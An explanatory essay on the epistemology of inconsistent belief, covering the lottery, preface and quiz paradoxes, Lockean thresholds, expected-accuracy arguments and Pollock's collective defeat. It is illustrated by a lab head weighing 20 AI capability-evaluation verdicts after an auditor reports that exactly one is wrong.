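# Whether to believe any of several equally supported evaluation verdicts when one is known to be wrong

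## What is the problem with a set of verdicts known to include an error?

Suppose a person has good evidence for each of many conclusions, then learns that one of them is false but not which one. Each conclusion still looks about as well supported as it did before. Philosophers in epistemology, the study of knowledge and belief, have disagreed since the early 1960s about which of the conclusions, if any, the person may go on believing.

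The problem can arise wherever people draw many conclusions by the same standard, as they do when evaluating AI models. Suppose a laboratory tests 20 related models for a dangerous capability and judges every one to be below the threshold for counting as dangerous. Each judgement is a verdict, meaning a yes-or-no conclusion from an evaluation, and all 20 are equally well supported. An auditor with an excellent record then checks the work and reports that exactly one verdict is wrong, but cannot say which. So one of the models is dangerous, and the laboratory's head of evaluations has no evidence that points to it.

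### Four responses

She can keep believing all 20 verdicts while also believing the auditor, believe none of the verdicts, or keep some and drop others. Ideally, she would believe every verdict except the false one, but she can't tell which one that is.

Clayton Littlejohn (2024), in *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?*, weighs the same choices using a visitor's book. Over a year, each visiting friend writes a new fact in the book, and the last friend writes that one of the earlier entries is mistaken. Littlejohn argues that it would be dogmatic for the host to disbelieve the last friend after believing all the others, arbitrary to believe only some of the earlier entries, and far too sceptical to believe nothing in the book. He also rejects the advice to believe everything except the false entry, as "far too externalist". Externalists hold that the standing of a belief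 can depend on facts to which the believer has no access. If model 13 is the dangerous one, the advice is to believe the verdicts on models 1 to 12 and 14 to 20. The head of evaluations cannot follow it, because her evidence about model 13 is just as good as her evidence about model 12. Littlejohn favours the remaining option, believing every entry, including the last.

Keeping some of the verdicts creates another problem. Suppose she drops only the verdict on model 20, which she picked at random. The 19 verdicts she keeps, together with the auditor's report, entail that model 20 is dangerous, though she has no evidence against that model in particular. To avoid this, she would have to drop at least two verdicts, and she would then need a reason for choosing those.

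In real life she might find a reason to suspect one verdict more than the others. Martin Smith, in *Is it ever rational to hold inconsistent beliefs?*, says that a person in this position would have to compare the evidence for each conclusion and consider whether some of the conclusions are true or false together. If the verdicts on models 6 and 13 must be either both right or both wrong, neither is a good candidate for the one mistake, even if the evidence for both is fairly weak. Two stipulations rule out such reasons. Equal support means that no verdict has better evidence than any other. Epistemic independence means that, before the auditor's report, learning that one verdict is true or false would give her no evidence about the rest. Smith calls the pair somewhat artificial, and independence is a large assumption for 20 related models. It is still worth making at first, because it leaves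 her knowing that there is an error but with no clue to which verdict is wrong.

### Belief, confidence and two principles

Confidence comes in degrees. The head of evaluations might be 90 or 99 per cent confident that model 7 is below the threshold. Outright belief does not come in degrees, since she either takes that claim to be true or does not.

Littlejohn illustrates the difference with emotions. Someone who is pleased that the dog is in the yard is convinced that it is there, while someone who hopes so wishes for it without being convinced. If you ask a man why he fears that the dog is in the yard, he may offer evidence, such as that the owner often forgets to bring it in. If you ask him why he is pleased that it is there, he will tell you what is good about it, such as that the dog needs the air, because you both already take the fact as settled. Similarly, a head of evaluations who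 hopes that model 7 is below the threshold may want exactly the same thing as one who is relieved that it is, but only the second is convinced that it is.

The puzzle about the 20 verdicts concerns outright belief, but people also use "think" and "believe" for something much weaker. If Venus Williams has a 40 per cent chance of winning a tournament and nobody else has more than 10 per cent, it is natural to say "I think Venus will win", even though she probably won't. Littlejohn grants that some philosophers treat belief as this kind of best guess, but he points out that a best guess does not make anyone pleased or displeased at the result. A best guess would also be a strange reason to feel relieved about a dangerous model.

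A belief is justified when the person's evidence supports it well enough. Good test results can justify the belief that model 7 is below the threshold, but a hunch cannot, even if it is correct. Justified beliefs can be false, because good test results sometimes mislead. If justified beliefs had to be true, there would be no puzzle, since truths never conflict. Many authors in this debate use "rational" to mean "justified". Smith distinguishes the two because he thinks keeping a belief can be a person's best option for a while after it has lost its justification.

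Two principles about justification cause the trouble:

- The consistency principle: the propositions a person is justified in believing can all be true together. If the head of evaluations is justified in believing the auditor, she cannot also be justified in believing all 20 verdicts.
- Conjunction closure: if a person is justified in believing each of several propositions, she is justified in believing that all of them are true. If the head of evaluations is justified in believing that model 1 is below the threshold, that model 2 is, and so on up to model 20, she is justified in believing that none of the 20 is dangerous.

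Both look harmless. An official who has properly cleared every item on a list would expect to be able to sign off the list.

### How the contradiction arises

Write V1 for the proposition that model 1 is below the threshold, V2 for the same proposition about model 2, and so on to V20. The argument then runs:

1. On the strength of the evaluations, the head of evaluations is justified in believing V1, justified in believing V2, and so on for each of the 20.
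2. On the auditor's word, she is justified in believing that exactly one of V1 to V20 is false.
3. By step 1 and conjunction closure, she is justified in believing that V1 to V20 are all true.
4. By steps 2 and 3 and conjunction closure again, she is justified in believing that exactly one of V1 to V20 is false and that all of them are true.

The proposition in step 4 cannot be true, and few philosophers think that anyone can be justified in believing an explicit contradiction, so something earlier in the argument must be rejected. An at-least-one report, in which the auditor says only that one or more of the verdicts are wrong, would lead to the same contradiction, since it also rules out the proposition in step 3. She also learns from an exactly-one report that the other 19 verdicts are right.

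The example makes the auditor reliable, so there is little room to dispute step 2. That leaves step 1 and conjunction closure. If she rejects conjunction closure, step 3 no longer follows and she avoids the contradiction, but her beliefs are still inconsistent. She knows that her 21 beliefs (the 20 verdicts plus the auditor's report) cannot all be true, so under the consistency principle she cannot be justified in holding all of them. Anyone who thinks all 21 are justified must therefore give up both principles. The alternative is to keep both principles and reject step 1, on the grounds that the auditor's report has taken away her justification for at least some of the verdicts.

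### The lottery, the preface and the quiz

The modern debate began with a lottery example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, Henry Kyburg pointed out in 1961 that conjunction closure conflicts with the common scientific policy of accepting a hypothesis once its probability is high enough. In a lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, a rule that permits belief in anything with a probability of at least 0.99 permits the belief that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for all 100. It also permits the belief that not all of them will lose. With conjunction closure, the rule therefore permits the contradictory belief that all the tickets will lose and that not all of them will.

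Kyburg gave up conjunction closure. He held that it is irrational to believe a single proposition that could not be true, but that it can be rational to hold a set of beliefs that must contain a falsehood. But a philosophical paradox is commonly a set of claims that are individually plausible and cannot all be true, and if such sets are tolerable, it is hard to see why anyone should try to solve paradoxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a reply on Kyburg's behalf, that an inconsistency is tolerable in a large set but becomes intolerable as the set shrinks. That seems right at the extremes. If the laboratory had only two models and the auditor said that exactly one verdict was wrong, hardly anyone would go on believing both. It is not obvious whether 20 verdicts count as a large set or a small one.

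The lottery is a poor match for the evaluations. Nobody has examined ticket 57, and the only reason to think it will lose is the odds. Smith notes that most philosophers deny that anyone can know, before hearing the result, that a particular ticket has lost, and he sees no reason to regard such beliefs as rational. A critic can therefore reject Kyburg's rule and keep conjunction closure. The head of evaluations has tested every model, so the same criticism does not obviously apply to her verdicts.

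*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson 1965) describes a case that does not depend on odds. Makinson noticed that authors sometimes do more than take responsibility for any mistakes in their books and say that there are mistakes. The mathematician R. L. Wilder, for example, thanked his colleagues and added that "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein are not their fault". An author might believe every statement in her new book but also believe that not all of them are true, because readers found errors in her earlier books. Each of her beliefs seems rational, yet she knows that they cannot all be true.

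Makinson tentatively suggested that each belief in a set can be rational without the set being rational. He thought his example shows only that each of the author's beliefs is rational, which is surprising but not paradoxical. He admitted the "perhaps unwelcome implication" that the author must change some of her beliefs if she is to have a rational set. He did not say which ones, and the head of evaluations needs to know that. *The preface paradox dissolved* (1987) describes the author's predicament as a duty to give up beliefs she has a right to keep. Makinson later counted the possibility of rational inconsistent belief among the lessons of the two cases in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), and looked for criteria for when a person may reasonably keep an inconsistent set of beliefs.

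But Smith doubts that the author has to believe her book contains errors. She can be humble by writing that there might be errors, or even that there are likely to be some. Writing that there are errors is a stronger claim, and he does not find it especially humble. He thinks a reviewer would be out of line to declare that the book contained errors purely because it was long and ambitious, and that a reviewer who wants to make the claim should find some. The author is in no better position to make it, since her evidence for the statements in the book is even stronger than the reviewer's. If Smith is right, the author is highly confident that there is an error somewhere but does not outright believe it, so her outright beliefs are consistent.

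This reply is not decisive, because Makinson's author also has a record of past mistakes, which is better evidence of error than the book's length. A theory that treats high probability as enough for justified belief would also count her belief that the book contains errors as justified. Smith answers that nobody can rely on such a theory to establish the case and then use the case as evidence against rival theories. That seems fair, and it makes the preface an unreliable test of theories of justified belief.

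The quiz is a better example than the preface. In *What is rational belief?*, Julien Dutant and Littlejohn (2023) describe someone who confidently answers a quiz on a wide range of topics, all of which she knows a great deal about. The quizmaster then announces that she knew every answer except one. In Smith's retelling, there are 100 questions, and the quizmaster says that exactly one answer is wrong without saying which. The answers are things like "Sacramento is the capital of California" and "the House of Lancaster fought the House of York in the Wars of the Roses". The quiz-taker doesn't have to infer from her own fallibility that there is probably a mistake, because a reliable source has told her that there is one, and people often form outright beliefs on that basis. Dutant and Littlejohn added the quizmaster for this reason, conceding that in the usual version of the preface the author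 may not believe that her book contains errors. They also have the quiz-taker memorize the questions and answers, so that nobody can object that she has lost track of what she believes.

Even so, they think it is unhelpful to make too much of the difference between believing there is an error and strongly suspecting one, since either can threaten a person's other beliefs. Smith puts more weight on the difference. He finds the quiz much more persuasive than the preface, and agrees that the quiz-taker would be overreacting if she immediately stopped believing all her answers.

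Other cases have the same structure. In *Who Cares What You Accurately Believe?*, Littlejohn imagines a person who memorises a phone book and then finds part of an errata slip. The slip lists one error, but the part giving its location has been torn off. Smith traces an early quiz case to a 1991 paper by Sharon Ryan, who did not think inconsistent beliefs were rational in that case.

Before the auditor arrived, the head of evaluations was in much the same position as the author. She might have thought that laboratories seldom get 20 verdicts out of 20 right, and Smith's argument would have let her stop at concluding that an error was likely. The auditor's report puts her in the quiz-taker's position. She can no longer make her beliefs consistent by treating the error as merely likely, so if she has to give up a belief, it must be one about a particular model.

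## How probable is each verdict, and is high probability enough for belief?

The head of evaluations knows that exactly one of her 20 verdicts is false, and no verdict is more likely than another to be the false one. The verdict on model 7 therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of being false and is 95 per cent likely to be true. With n verdicts, the chances of being the false one are equal and add up to 1, so each verdict is false with probability 1/n and true with probability 1 − 1/n.

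This formula does not depend on the quality of the evaluations. Each verdict is 95 per cent likely after the auditor's report, whether it was 80 or 99 per cent likely before. The verdicts need not be independent either, provided each is equally likely to be the false one given the report. The linked verdicts on models 6 and 13 would break that condition. Neither could be the single mistake, so each of the other 18 would have a 1 in 18 chance of being false.

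The effect of an at-least-one report depends on how confident she was beforehand. Suppose each verdict was 95 per cent likely to be true and all were independent. The chance that all n were true was 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of at least one error was 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The report rules out only the possibility that all n are true. Every possibility in which the verdict on model 7 is false includes at least one error, so none of those is ruled out. The probability that this verdict is false therefore rises from 0.05 to 0.05 divided by the chance of at least one error, or 0.05/(1 − 0.95ⁿ), and the probability that it is true becomes 1 − 0.05/(1 − 0.95ⁿ).

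The table gives the results for four sizes of set, with every verdict starting at 0.95.

| Number of verdicts | Chance of at least one error before any report | Each verdict after an at-least-one report | Each verdict after an exactly-one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.098 | 0.487 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.226 | 0.779 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 0.642 | 0.922 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.994 | 0.950 | 0.99 |

The auditor's report that exactly one verdict is wrong sharply lowers her confidence in each verdict in a set of two but raises it in a set of 100, because she expected an average of 0.1 errors in the first set and five in the second. In a set of 20 she expected exactly one error, so the report leaves her confidence unchanged. Littlejohn gives an example with 100 letters from trusted relatives, each reporting a different death. The recipient is 95 per cent confident in each letter, and that confidence can rise to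 99 per cent when a reliable source says that one and only one is mistaken.

A report that at least one verdict is wrong can never raise her confidence in any of them, because it rules out only the possibility that all of them are true. In a set of 100 it hardly lowers her confidence either, since she was already 99.4 per cent sure that the set contained an error.

After a report that exactly one verdict is false, the verdicts are no longer independent, even if they were before. Suppose she re-examines model 1 and confirms that it is below the threshold. The error must then be among the other 19 verdicts, and the probability that each of them is true falls from 0.95 to 18/19, or about 0.947. The dependence matters more when she considers several verdicts together. Any k of the n verdicts are all true only if the false one is among the other n − k, which has probability 1 − k/n. With 20 verdicts,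 that is 0.9 for any two, 0.5 for any ten and 0.05 for any 19.

### The Lockean view

So each verdict has a probability of 0.95, but the head of evaluations still has to decide whether to believe it. On the Lockean view, it is rational to believe a proposition if and only if it is rational to have confidence in it above some threshold. Richard Foley named the view in 1992, because he found hints of it in John Locke's discussion of probability and degrees of assent. Most Lockeans put the threshold above 0.5. With a lower one, a person could rationally believe both that a fair coin will land heads and that it will land tails.

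If the threshold is 0.9, she may go on believing all 20 verdicts and believe the auditor too, but if it is 0.96, she must give up all 20. On this view, she never has to keep some and drop others, because the verdicts are equally probable and so all fall on the same side of any fixed threshold. She therefore avoids the arbitrary choice that made a partial retreat unattractive. The size of the set also matters, since with a threshold of 0.9 and only five verdicts, each at 0.8, she would have to suspend judgement on all five.

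All this depends on a threshold that so far has not been justified. If philosophers chose it to get the answers they wanted, the Lockean view would not explain much. Some have tried to derive it from the aim of having accurate beliefs.

### A threshold from expected accuracy

In *Dr. Truthlove*, Easwaran (2015) imagines an author who loves believing truths, hates believing falsehoods, and has just written a book, saying in the preface that it contains an error. In *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, Dorst credits Easwaran with first proving the threshold result and cites related 2015 work by Easwaran and Branden Fitelson.

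Let R be the value of a true belief and W the cost of a false one, and let suspending judgement count for zero. If a proposition has probability p, the expected value of believing it is pR − (1 − p)W. Believing beats suspending when this is above zero:

1. pR − (1 − p)W > 0
2. pR + pW > W
3. p > W/(R + W)

Suppose a true belief is worth 1, a false one is worth −9, and suspending judgment is worth 0. Believing a verdict is then better than suspending judgment only if the verdict's probability is above 9/10. If exactly one of five equally supported verdicts is known to be wrong, each has a probability of 0.8, and believing it has an expected value of 0.8 − (0.2 × 9), or −1, so it is better to suspend judgment. With 20 verdicts, each has a probability of 0.95, and believing it has an expected value of 0.95 − (0.05 × 9), or 0.5, so it is better to believe each one.

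If she believes all 20 verdicts, she is certain to have 19 true beliefs and one false one, for a total score of 19 − 9 = 10. Suspending judgment on all of them scores 0. Dropping one verdict at random would lower her score by half a point on average, because the dropped verdict is probably true. By this measure, believing all 20 is her best option unless she can find the mistake, even though she knows that the set is inconsistent. With five verdicts, believing all of them is certain to score 4 − 9 = −5, so she should not do it.

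The argument shows that a threshold exists for given values of R and W, but it doesn't settle those values. She may believe every verdict after an exactly-one report when n is greater than 1 + W/R. If a false belief is 99 times as bad as a true one is good, she needs more than 100 verdicts. Dorst argues that W must at least be greater than R, since otherwise a person could gain overall by believing both that a fair coin will land heads and that it will land tails. This restriction is weak, because if W is only one and a half times R, the threshold is 0.6, and someone with three verdicts could believe all three while knowing that one was false. A Lockean who finds this unacceptable has to explain why W should be larger relative to R.

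The result also depends on adding up scores for separate beliefs. A critic might object that beliefs should be judged together, because a belief's value can depend on what else the person believes. Dorst thinks a threshold still follows. If the head of evaluations forms her beliefs one at a time, she can compare her current set at each step with that set plus one more belief. The addition makes the set more accurate if the new belief is true and less accurate if it is false. This comparison gives a threshold for the last belief she considers. The order in which she considers the models should not affect what it is rational to believe, so every verdict must have such a threshold.

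This argument will not persuade someone who thinks consistency is worth having for its own sake. They can say that adding a twentieth verdict makes the set worse even if the verdict is true, because the set is then inconsistent with the auditor's report. Dorst excludes this reply at the start by counting only considerations of accuracy. He notes that Hempel, Levi and Maher also asked what a person should believe given how valuable truth is and how bad error is, but they also required her to believe whatever follows from her beliefs. He says this requirement was the only reason they did not arrive at the Lockean view. The argument is therefore good evidence that the aim of accuracy does not require consistency, but it leaves open whether something else does.

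*Lockean Beliefs, Dutch Books, and Scoring Systems* (2021) gives two independent characterisations of the sets of beliefs that fit the Lockean view. One uses a scoring system for accuracy, and the other uses the bets that a believer is disposed to make.

### Giving up conjunction closure

If the Lockean view is right, conjunction closure must be rejected. The head of evaluations can be justified in believing each of the 20 verdicts at 0.95, but the proposition that all 20 are true has a probability of zero after the auditor's report. Even before the report its probability was only 0.36, so conjunction closure would have required her to believe that every verdict was right when it was more likely that at least one was wrong. To a Lockean, that is a good reason to reject the principle even without the auditor's report. Some philosophers, including Smith, can resist the argument because they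 accept that it can be rational to believe something highly improbable.

Kyburg (1997), in *Probabilistic Acceptance*, points out that a rule of accepting whatever is probable enough never leads a person to accept any single statement that contradicts itself, because a contradiction is never probable. The rule can lead her to accept several statements that cannot all be true, but he thinks people already tolerate this. Scientists can be sure that each measurement is accurate to within three standard deviations, and equally sure that at least one of a thousand such measurements is not. Often they have no particular measurement to reject, so they cannot follow the usual advice to resolve an inconsistency by finding and removing the false statement.

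One worry is that beliefs become useless if nobody may combine them. If the laboratory wants to build a product out of models 3 and 8, it needs to know that both are below the threshold. Being entitled to believe each verdict separately would be little help if the evaluator could never combine them. Kyburg allows a limited form of combination. If each of k statements has a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is the largest chance of error the evaluator will accept in a single statement, their conjunction has a probability of at least 1 − kε. This is because the conjunction is false only if at least one of the statements is false, and the chance of that is at most the sum of their separate chances of being false.

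With ε at 0.05, two verdicts are at least 90 per cent likely to both be true, and ten are at least 50 per cent likely to all be true. These match the figures from the exactly-one report. Errors usually overlap to some extent, which makes a conjunction more probable than the minimum. For example, ten independent verdicts at 0.95 have about a 60 per cent chance of all being true. But when exactly one verdict is false, errors cannot overlap, so the probability of the conjunction falls to Kyburg's limit.

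The limit also helps answer a question left over from the lottery: how large must a set be before its inconsistency becomes tolerable? Kyburg points out that a contradiction cannot follow from fewer than 1/ε statements accepted in this way. At a threshold of 0.9, fewer than ten beliefs can never produce a contradiction, and at 0.99, fewer than 100 can't. Twenty verdicts therefore count as a large set at a threshold of 0.9 but a small one at 0.99. This explains, without a separate rule for small sets, why almost nobody would keep two verdicts after hearing that one was wrong.

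James Hawthorne and Luc Bovens develop this idea into a logic of belief in *The Preface, the Lottery, and the Logic of Belief* (1999). They use lotteries and prefaces to infer a person's confidence threshold for belief from what she believes. If she believes that her ticket will lose in a lottery with 100 tickets but suspends judgement when there are ten, her threshold lies between 0.9 and 0.99. Similarly, if the head of evaluations would keep believing each of 20 verdicts after a report that exactly one is wrong, but would not keep believing each of five, her threshold lies between 0.8 and 0.95. If she believes a proposition, she should also believe whatever follows from it alone, since that must be at least as probable. But she can't assume that a conclusion drawn from several beliefs together is as trustworthy as each of them.

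Kyburg also connects the probability threshold to decisions. On his account, accepting a statement means treating it as true within some range of circumstances. If the ratio of costs to benefits in those circumstances always lies between 1:3 and 3:1, a probability of 0.75 is in practice as good as certainty, because no bet against the statement within that range would be worth making. Combining statements narrows the range. In his example, a scientist rejects two hypotheses, each at the 1 per cent level. She can act on either rejection at stakes of up to about 100 to 1, but on both together only up to about 50 to 1. This is a sensible way to use uncertain conclusions. But accepting a statement in this sense differs from simply being convinced that model 7 is below the threshold, because a person can accept a statement for one purpose and not for another.

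### A witness and a prison yard

The best-known objection to the Lockean view is that the source of a probability seems to matter as well as its size. Littlejohn compares two ways of learning about Uncle Vic. In one, Aunt Agnes writes that she saw him take part in an attack on a prison guard. In the other, there is no witness, but Vic was one of N prisoners in the yard when all but one of them, who knew nothing of the plan, attacked the guard. The second case offers only naked statistical evidence, which gives just the proportion of cases in which a claim is true.

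Suppose Agnes's letter makes it 95 per cent likely that Vic was involved. If there were 100 prisoners in the yard, the statistics make it 99 per cent likely. Yet most philosophers who write about such cases think that a relative could reasonably blame Vic, or be disappointed in him, because of the letter but not because of the statistics. If the difference is that only the letter makes it reasonable to believe he did it, then high probability is not enough for rational belief. Moving the threshold won't help, because unless Agnes is perfectly reliable, the statistics from a large enough yard will make his involvement more probable than her letter does.

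Lotteries raise the same difficulty. Littlejohn and Dutant, in *Knowledge and Prizes*, point out that a person can rationally believe that Arsenal lost after reading it in the newspaper. Newspapers make mistakes more often than a given ticket wins a large lottery. A probability threshold high enough to rule out believing that a ticket has lost would therefore also rule out the belief about Arsenal, along with much of what people learn by looking and listening. The ordinary reaction is that a person may believe the newspaper's report but not that the ticket has lost. Littlejohn and Dutant think that taking this reaction seriously means accepting that a person may be more confident of one proposition than another and yet be entitled to believe only the second, a possibility they call initially surprising.

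In the prison yard, exactly one of N prisoners is innocent, so the chance that Vic took part is 1 − 1/N, the same as the chance that any given verdict is correct. With 20 prisoners it is 0.95. Now suppose the laboratory had never tested its models, and the auditor had said only that 19 of the 20 were below the threshold. Each model would again have a 95 per cent chance of being below it. The Lockean view has to treat this case like the original, even though the head of evaluations originally had good test results for every model. Many people would be willing to believe that a tested model was below the threshold, but not an untested one. Anyone who shares that reaction has a reason to doubt that a probability of 0.95 alone settles whether to believe a verdict.

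Explanationism, which Littlejohn and Dutant take from Kevin McCain and Luca Moretti, is one of several accounts of what naked statistics lack. It holds that a belief is justified when it belongs to, or follows from, the best explanation of the evidence. Arsenal's loss is a good explanation of the newspaper's report that they lost. The holder of ticket 57 in a fair lottery knows only how the lottery works, and the hypothesis that the ticket lost explains this no better than the hypothesis that it won. Explanationism gives a reason to value the tests of model 7, since the best explanation of the model's results might be that it is below the threshold. The next two sections discuss the normic view, which explains the difference between the newspaper and the lottery by what would normally be true, and the probable-knowledge view, which explains it by what a person could know.

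### What a Lockean can say

The simplest Lockean reply, which Foley gives, is that there is nothing wrong with believing that a lottery ticket will lose. He agrees that a person does not know her ticket will lose, whereas the author of a book can know many of the claims in it. But in a passage Littlejohn quotes, he says that this difference is due to what knowledge requires, and that rational belief requires less.

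The accuracy argument gives this reply some force. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets, if a true belief is again worth 1 and a false one −9, believing that a particular ticket will lose has an expected value of 0.999 − (0.001 × 9), or 0.99. Someone who suspends judgement, and who cares only about having true beliefs and avoiding false ones, is therefore choosing an option she expects to be worse. Littlejohn and Dutant take this argument seriously although they reject its conclusion. They think it creates a particular problem for explanationists. To make suspending the better choice in a lottery, an explanationist would have to hold that believing a truth without the right explanation is positively undesirable, not just less valuable than believing a well-explained one, and they think that is hard to defend. They reject the argument's conclusion by denying that truth alone is the thing worth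 having.

Dorst also appeals to the way people talk. Philosophers often use "belief" in a technical sense, so he looks at the more everyday word "think". People who are told that there is a 70 per cent chance of rain will say "I think it will rain". A professor who knows only that 90 per cent of students get good grades in a class can tell a student that she thinks he will find it manageable. It is natural to think that a friend's lottery ticket will lose. And it sounds odd to say that the dog is probably outside but that you don't think she is. Dorst draws on work by John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre, who also argue that "think" does not express a weaker state than "believe". If they are right, people routinely form beliefs on statistical evidence alone.

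That seems a fair description of the word "think", but it doesn't explain the difference between Agnes's letter and the prison yard. A relative can say "I think Vic did it" in both cases but can reasonably blame him in only one. Dorst accepts that an important state rules out the alternatives and requires more than statistics, but he identifies it with being sure. A person who is sure of something gives it a probability of 1, at least in her present context, and the statistics in a lottery or the prison yard can't make her sure.

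Dorst points out that the things a person is sure of must be consistent with one another. The head of evaluations can therefore think that each model is below the threshold while also thinking that one is not, but she cannot be sure of all 20 verdicts and of the auditor's report. If she must be sure that model 7 is safe before she can feel relieved about it or treat its safety as settled, she still has to decide which verdicts, if any, she may be sure of. The accuracy argument does not help her decide, because it applies to beliefs that she can hold at a probability of 0.95.

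Dorst would say that little is missing, because he thinks belief is just confidence. He imagines a philosopher who claims to have discovered a mental attitude called "thredence", which a person has whenever she is between 30 and 40 per cent confident of something. Nobody needs thredence to explain what people do, because their confidence already explains it, and Dorst thinks the same is true of belief. On that view, once the head of evaluations knows that each verdict has a probability of 0.95, she knows everything that matters about her position. The objection from blame challenges this, because if the letter and the prison yard can produce the same confidence but call for different reactions, something besides confidence matters.

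### Belief as a best guess

The everyday use of "think" leads some philosophers to a notion of belief even weaker than the Lockean one. Dorst imagines a lottery in which Steve holds 480 of the 1,000 tickets and 520 other people have one each. If someone asks who will win, it is natural to say "I think Steve will", though he has only a 48 per cent chance. If a single rival, Peterson, holds the other 520 tickets, the natural answer is Peterson, even though Steve's chances are the same. Dorst explains the difference by letting the threshold vary. When someone asks who will win, being wrong about the winner matters less, so the threshold for naming one drops until there is an answer. He still thinks it can never be rational to believe both a proposition and its negation.

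On the weak belief view, which Littlejohn attributes to Ben Holguín, Jeremy Goodman and others, there is no probability threshold for belief. It is rational to believe a proposition if and only if it is the best guess, meaning the most likely complete answer to the question under discussion. Rational belief therefore depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. If the question is whether Steve will win or lose, the best guess is that he will lose. If the question is who will win, there are 521 possible answers, and the best guess is Steve because he is the most likely winner.

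Littlejohn notes that this view, unlike the Lockean one, does not allow counterexamples to the consistency principle. Only one question is under discussion at a time, and a person's best guess is a single answer to it. If a colleague asks the head of evaluations whether model 7 is below the threshold, her best guess is yes. She will also say yes for each of the other 19 models if asked about them separately. If the question is how many verdicts are wrong, her best guess is one. These answers cannot all be true, but she never gives them all in response to the same question.

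She has no best guess when someone asks which of the 20 models are below the threshold, because there are 20 complete answers left, each leaving out a different model and each with a probability of 0.05. The laboratory has to answer this question when it summarizes its evaluations. Breaking it into 20 separate questions would only produce the list of 20 verdicts that she knows contains a mistake.

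## Does the known error defeat belief in every verdict?

Some philosophers think the head of evaluations cannot justifiably believe everything on that list. They accept the consistency principle, so they think the auditor's report must remove her justification for at least some of the 20 verdicts. Epistemologists call new evidence that does this a defeater.

One reason to insist on consistency is that conjunction closure is hard to give up in practice. Smith (2020), in *The Hardest Paradox for Closure*, imagines someone filling in a large truth table. If you put a T under each of 100 propositions, anyone looking on would say that you believed all 100. If you then hesitated over the column for their conjunction, you would seem not to know how to complete the table. Smith suspects there may be no psychological difference between believing each proposition and believing all of them together.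 If so, nobody could follow the advice to believe each of the 20 verdicts without believing that all 20 are right. The quiz seems to be a counterexample, though, because someone who stands by each of her answers and adds that one of them is wrong does not sound as if she believes they are all right.

### Collective defeat

John Pollock uses the idea of a prima facie reason, which justifies a belief unless the person also has a defeater (*The Paradox of the Preface*, 1986, which shares its title with Makinson's earlier article). Suppose you read a theorem in a textbook by an eminent topologist. Theorems in such books are very likely to be true, so you have a prima facie reason to believe it. You then learn from a review that a subtle error early in chapter 5 affects many of the later theorems, and yours is in that chapter. Nobody has shown that your theorem is false, but your reason for believing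 it is now much weaker.

For each ticket in a lottery, the odds give you an equally good prima facie reason to believe it will lose. You can't consistently accept all of these conclusions, and you have no reason to prefer some to others, so Pollock thinks you can't reasonably accept any. He calls this collective defeat.

Pollock derives the principle from the way that reasons compete. His derivation, applied to the verdict on model 7, runs as follows:

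1. The head of evaluations has equally good reasons for V1 to V20, and she is justified in believing the auditor.
2. The other 19 verdicts, together with the auditor's report, entail that V7 is false.
3. An argument is as good as its weakest link. None of the other 19 verdicts has less support than V7, so this argument against V7 is as good as her argument for it.
4. Equally good arguments for opposite conclusions cancel out, so she is not justified in believing either V7 or its negation.

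The same reasoning applies to each of the other verdicts, so she loses her justification for all of them. Pollock limits the principle to sets in which removing any one member would remove the conflict. Without that limit, she could add an unrelated belief to the set, such as that Paris is in France, and lose her justification for that too. The 20 verdicts meet the condition because any 19 of them could be true together.

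A Lockean will reject step 3. V7 is 95 per cent likely to be true, but there is only a 5 per cent chance that the other 19 verdicts are all true, so the argument against V7 is far weaker than the argument for it. Pollock's weakest-link principle doesn't account for how small risks add up, while Kyburg's limit on combining beliefs does. Pollock rejects Kyburg's position because he thinks it leaves deduction with no significant role in acquiring justified beliefs. That objection seems too strong, since Kyburg lets people combine a few highly probable beliefs at a time. But Kyburg's rule does prevent people from reasoning freely from everything they believe, which mathematicians and engineers often seem to do.

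### Why Pollock treats the preface differently

Pollock does not think that the author of a long book loses her justification for everything in it, and he explains why by comparing the preface paradox with the gambler's fallacy. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin six times and the first five tosses land heads. The chance of six heads in a row is only 1/64, so a gambler concludes that at least one of the six tosses will land tails, and that it must be the last. But the chance of at least one tail is 63/64 only before any of the results are known. Given five heads, it is the chance of a tail on the last toss, which is 1/2.

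An author who argues against one of her own claims in this way makes a similar mistake. Suppose her book contains 100 independent claims, each 95 per cent likely to be true. The chance of at least one error is 99.4 per cent, so she has good reason to believe there is one. To use this against claim 57, she has to suppose that the other 99 claims are true. But if they are, the chance of an error anywhere in the book is only 5 per cent, and she no longer has good reason to believe there is one.

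In a lottery with exactly one winner, if we suppose that every ticket except 57 has lost, it is still certain that there is a winner, so ticket 57 must have won. Pollock's contrast therefore depends on the fact that one ticket's losing makes another's losing less likely, whereas the truth of one claim in a book need not make any other claim less likely.

One objection is that a lottery can have independent tickets. Suppose each ticket has its own draw and a 1 in 100 chance of winning a prize. Learning that one ticket has lost then gives you no evidence about the others. With 1,000 tickets, the chance that at least one wins is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent. By Pollock's reasoning this lottery is like the preface, so collective defeat no longer stops you from believing that each ticket has lost. Yet your only evidence about ticket 57 is still the odds. If you shouldn't believe that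 a ticket in an ordinary lottery has lost, it is hard to see why separate draws would change that. The problem with lottery beliefs must therefore be something other than the dependence between tickets.

The objection does not help the head of evaluations. Even if she supposes that the other 19 verdicts are right, she still has the auditor's word that there is an error, so she would have to conclude that V7 is wrong. In this respect she is like someone with a ticket in an ordinary lottery, and Pollock's principle removes her justification for all 20 verdicts, however good the tests were.

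### Ryan's principle

Sharon Ryan reaches the same result more directly. Her "avoid falsity principle" (1996), as Smith reports it, concerns a set of competing statements, each of which a person has good reason to believe. If the person also has good reason to believe that at least one of them is false, or is justified in suspending judgement about whether at least one is, then the person is not justified in believing any of them. Smith says that a set appears to count as competing under Ryan's definition whenever there is good reason to believe that it contains a falsehood. The auditor's report would therefore be enough to remove the justification for all 20 verdicts.

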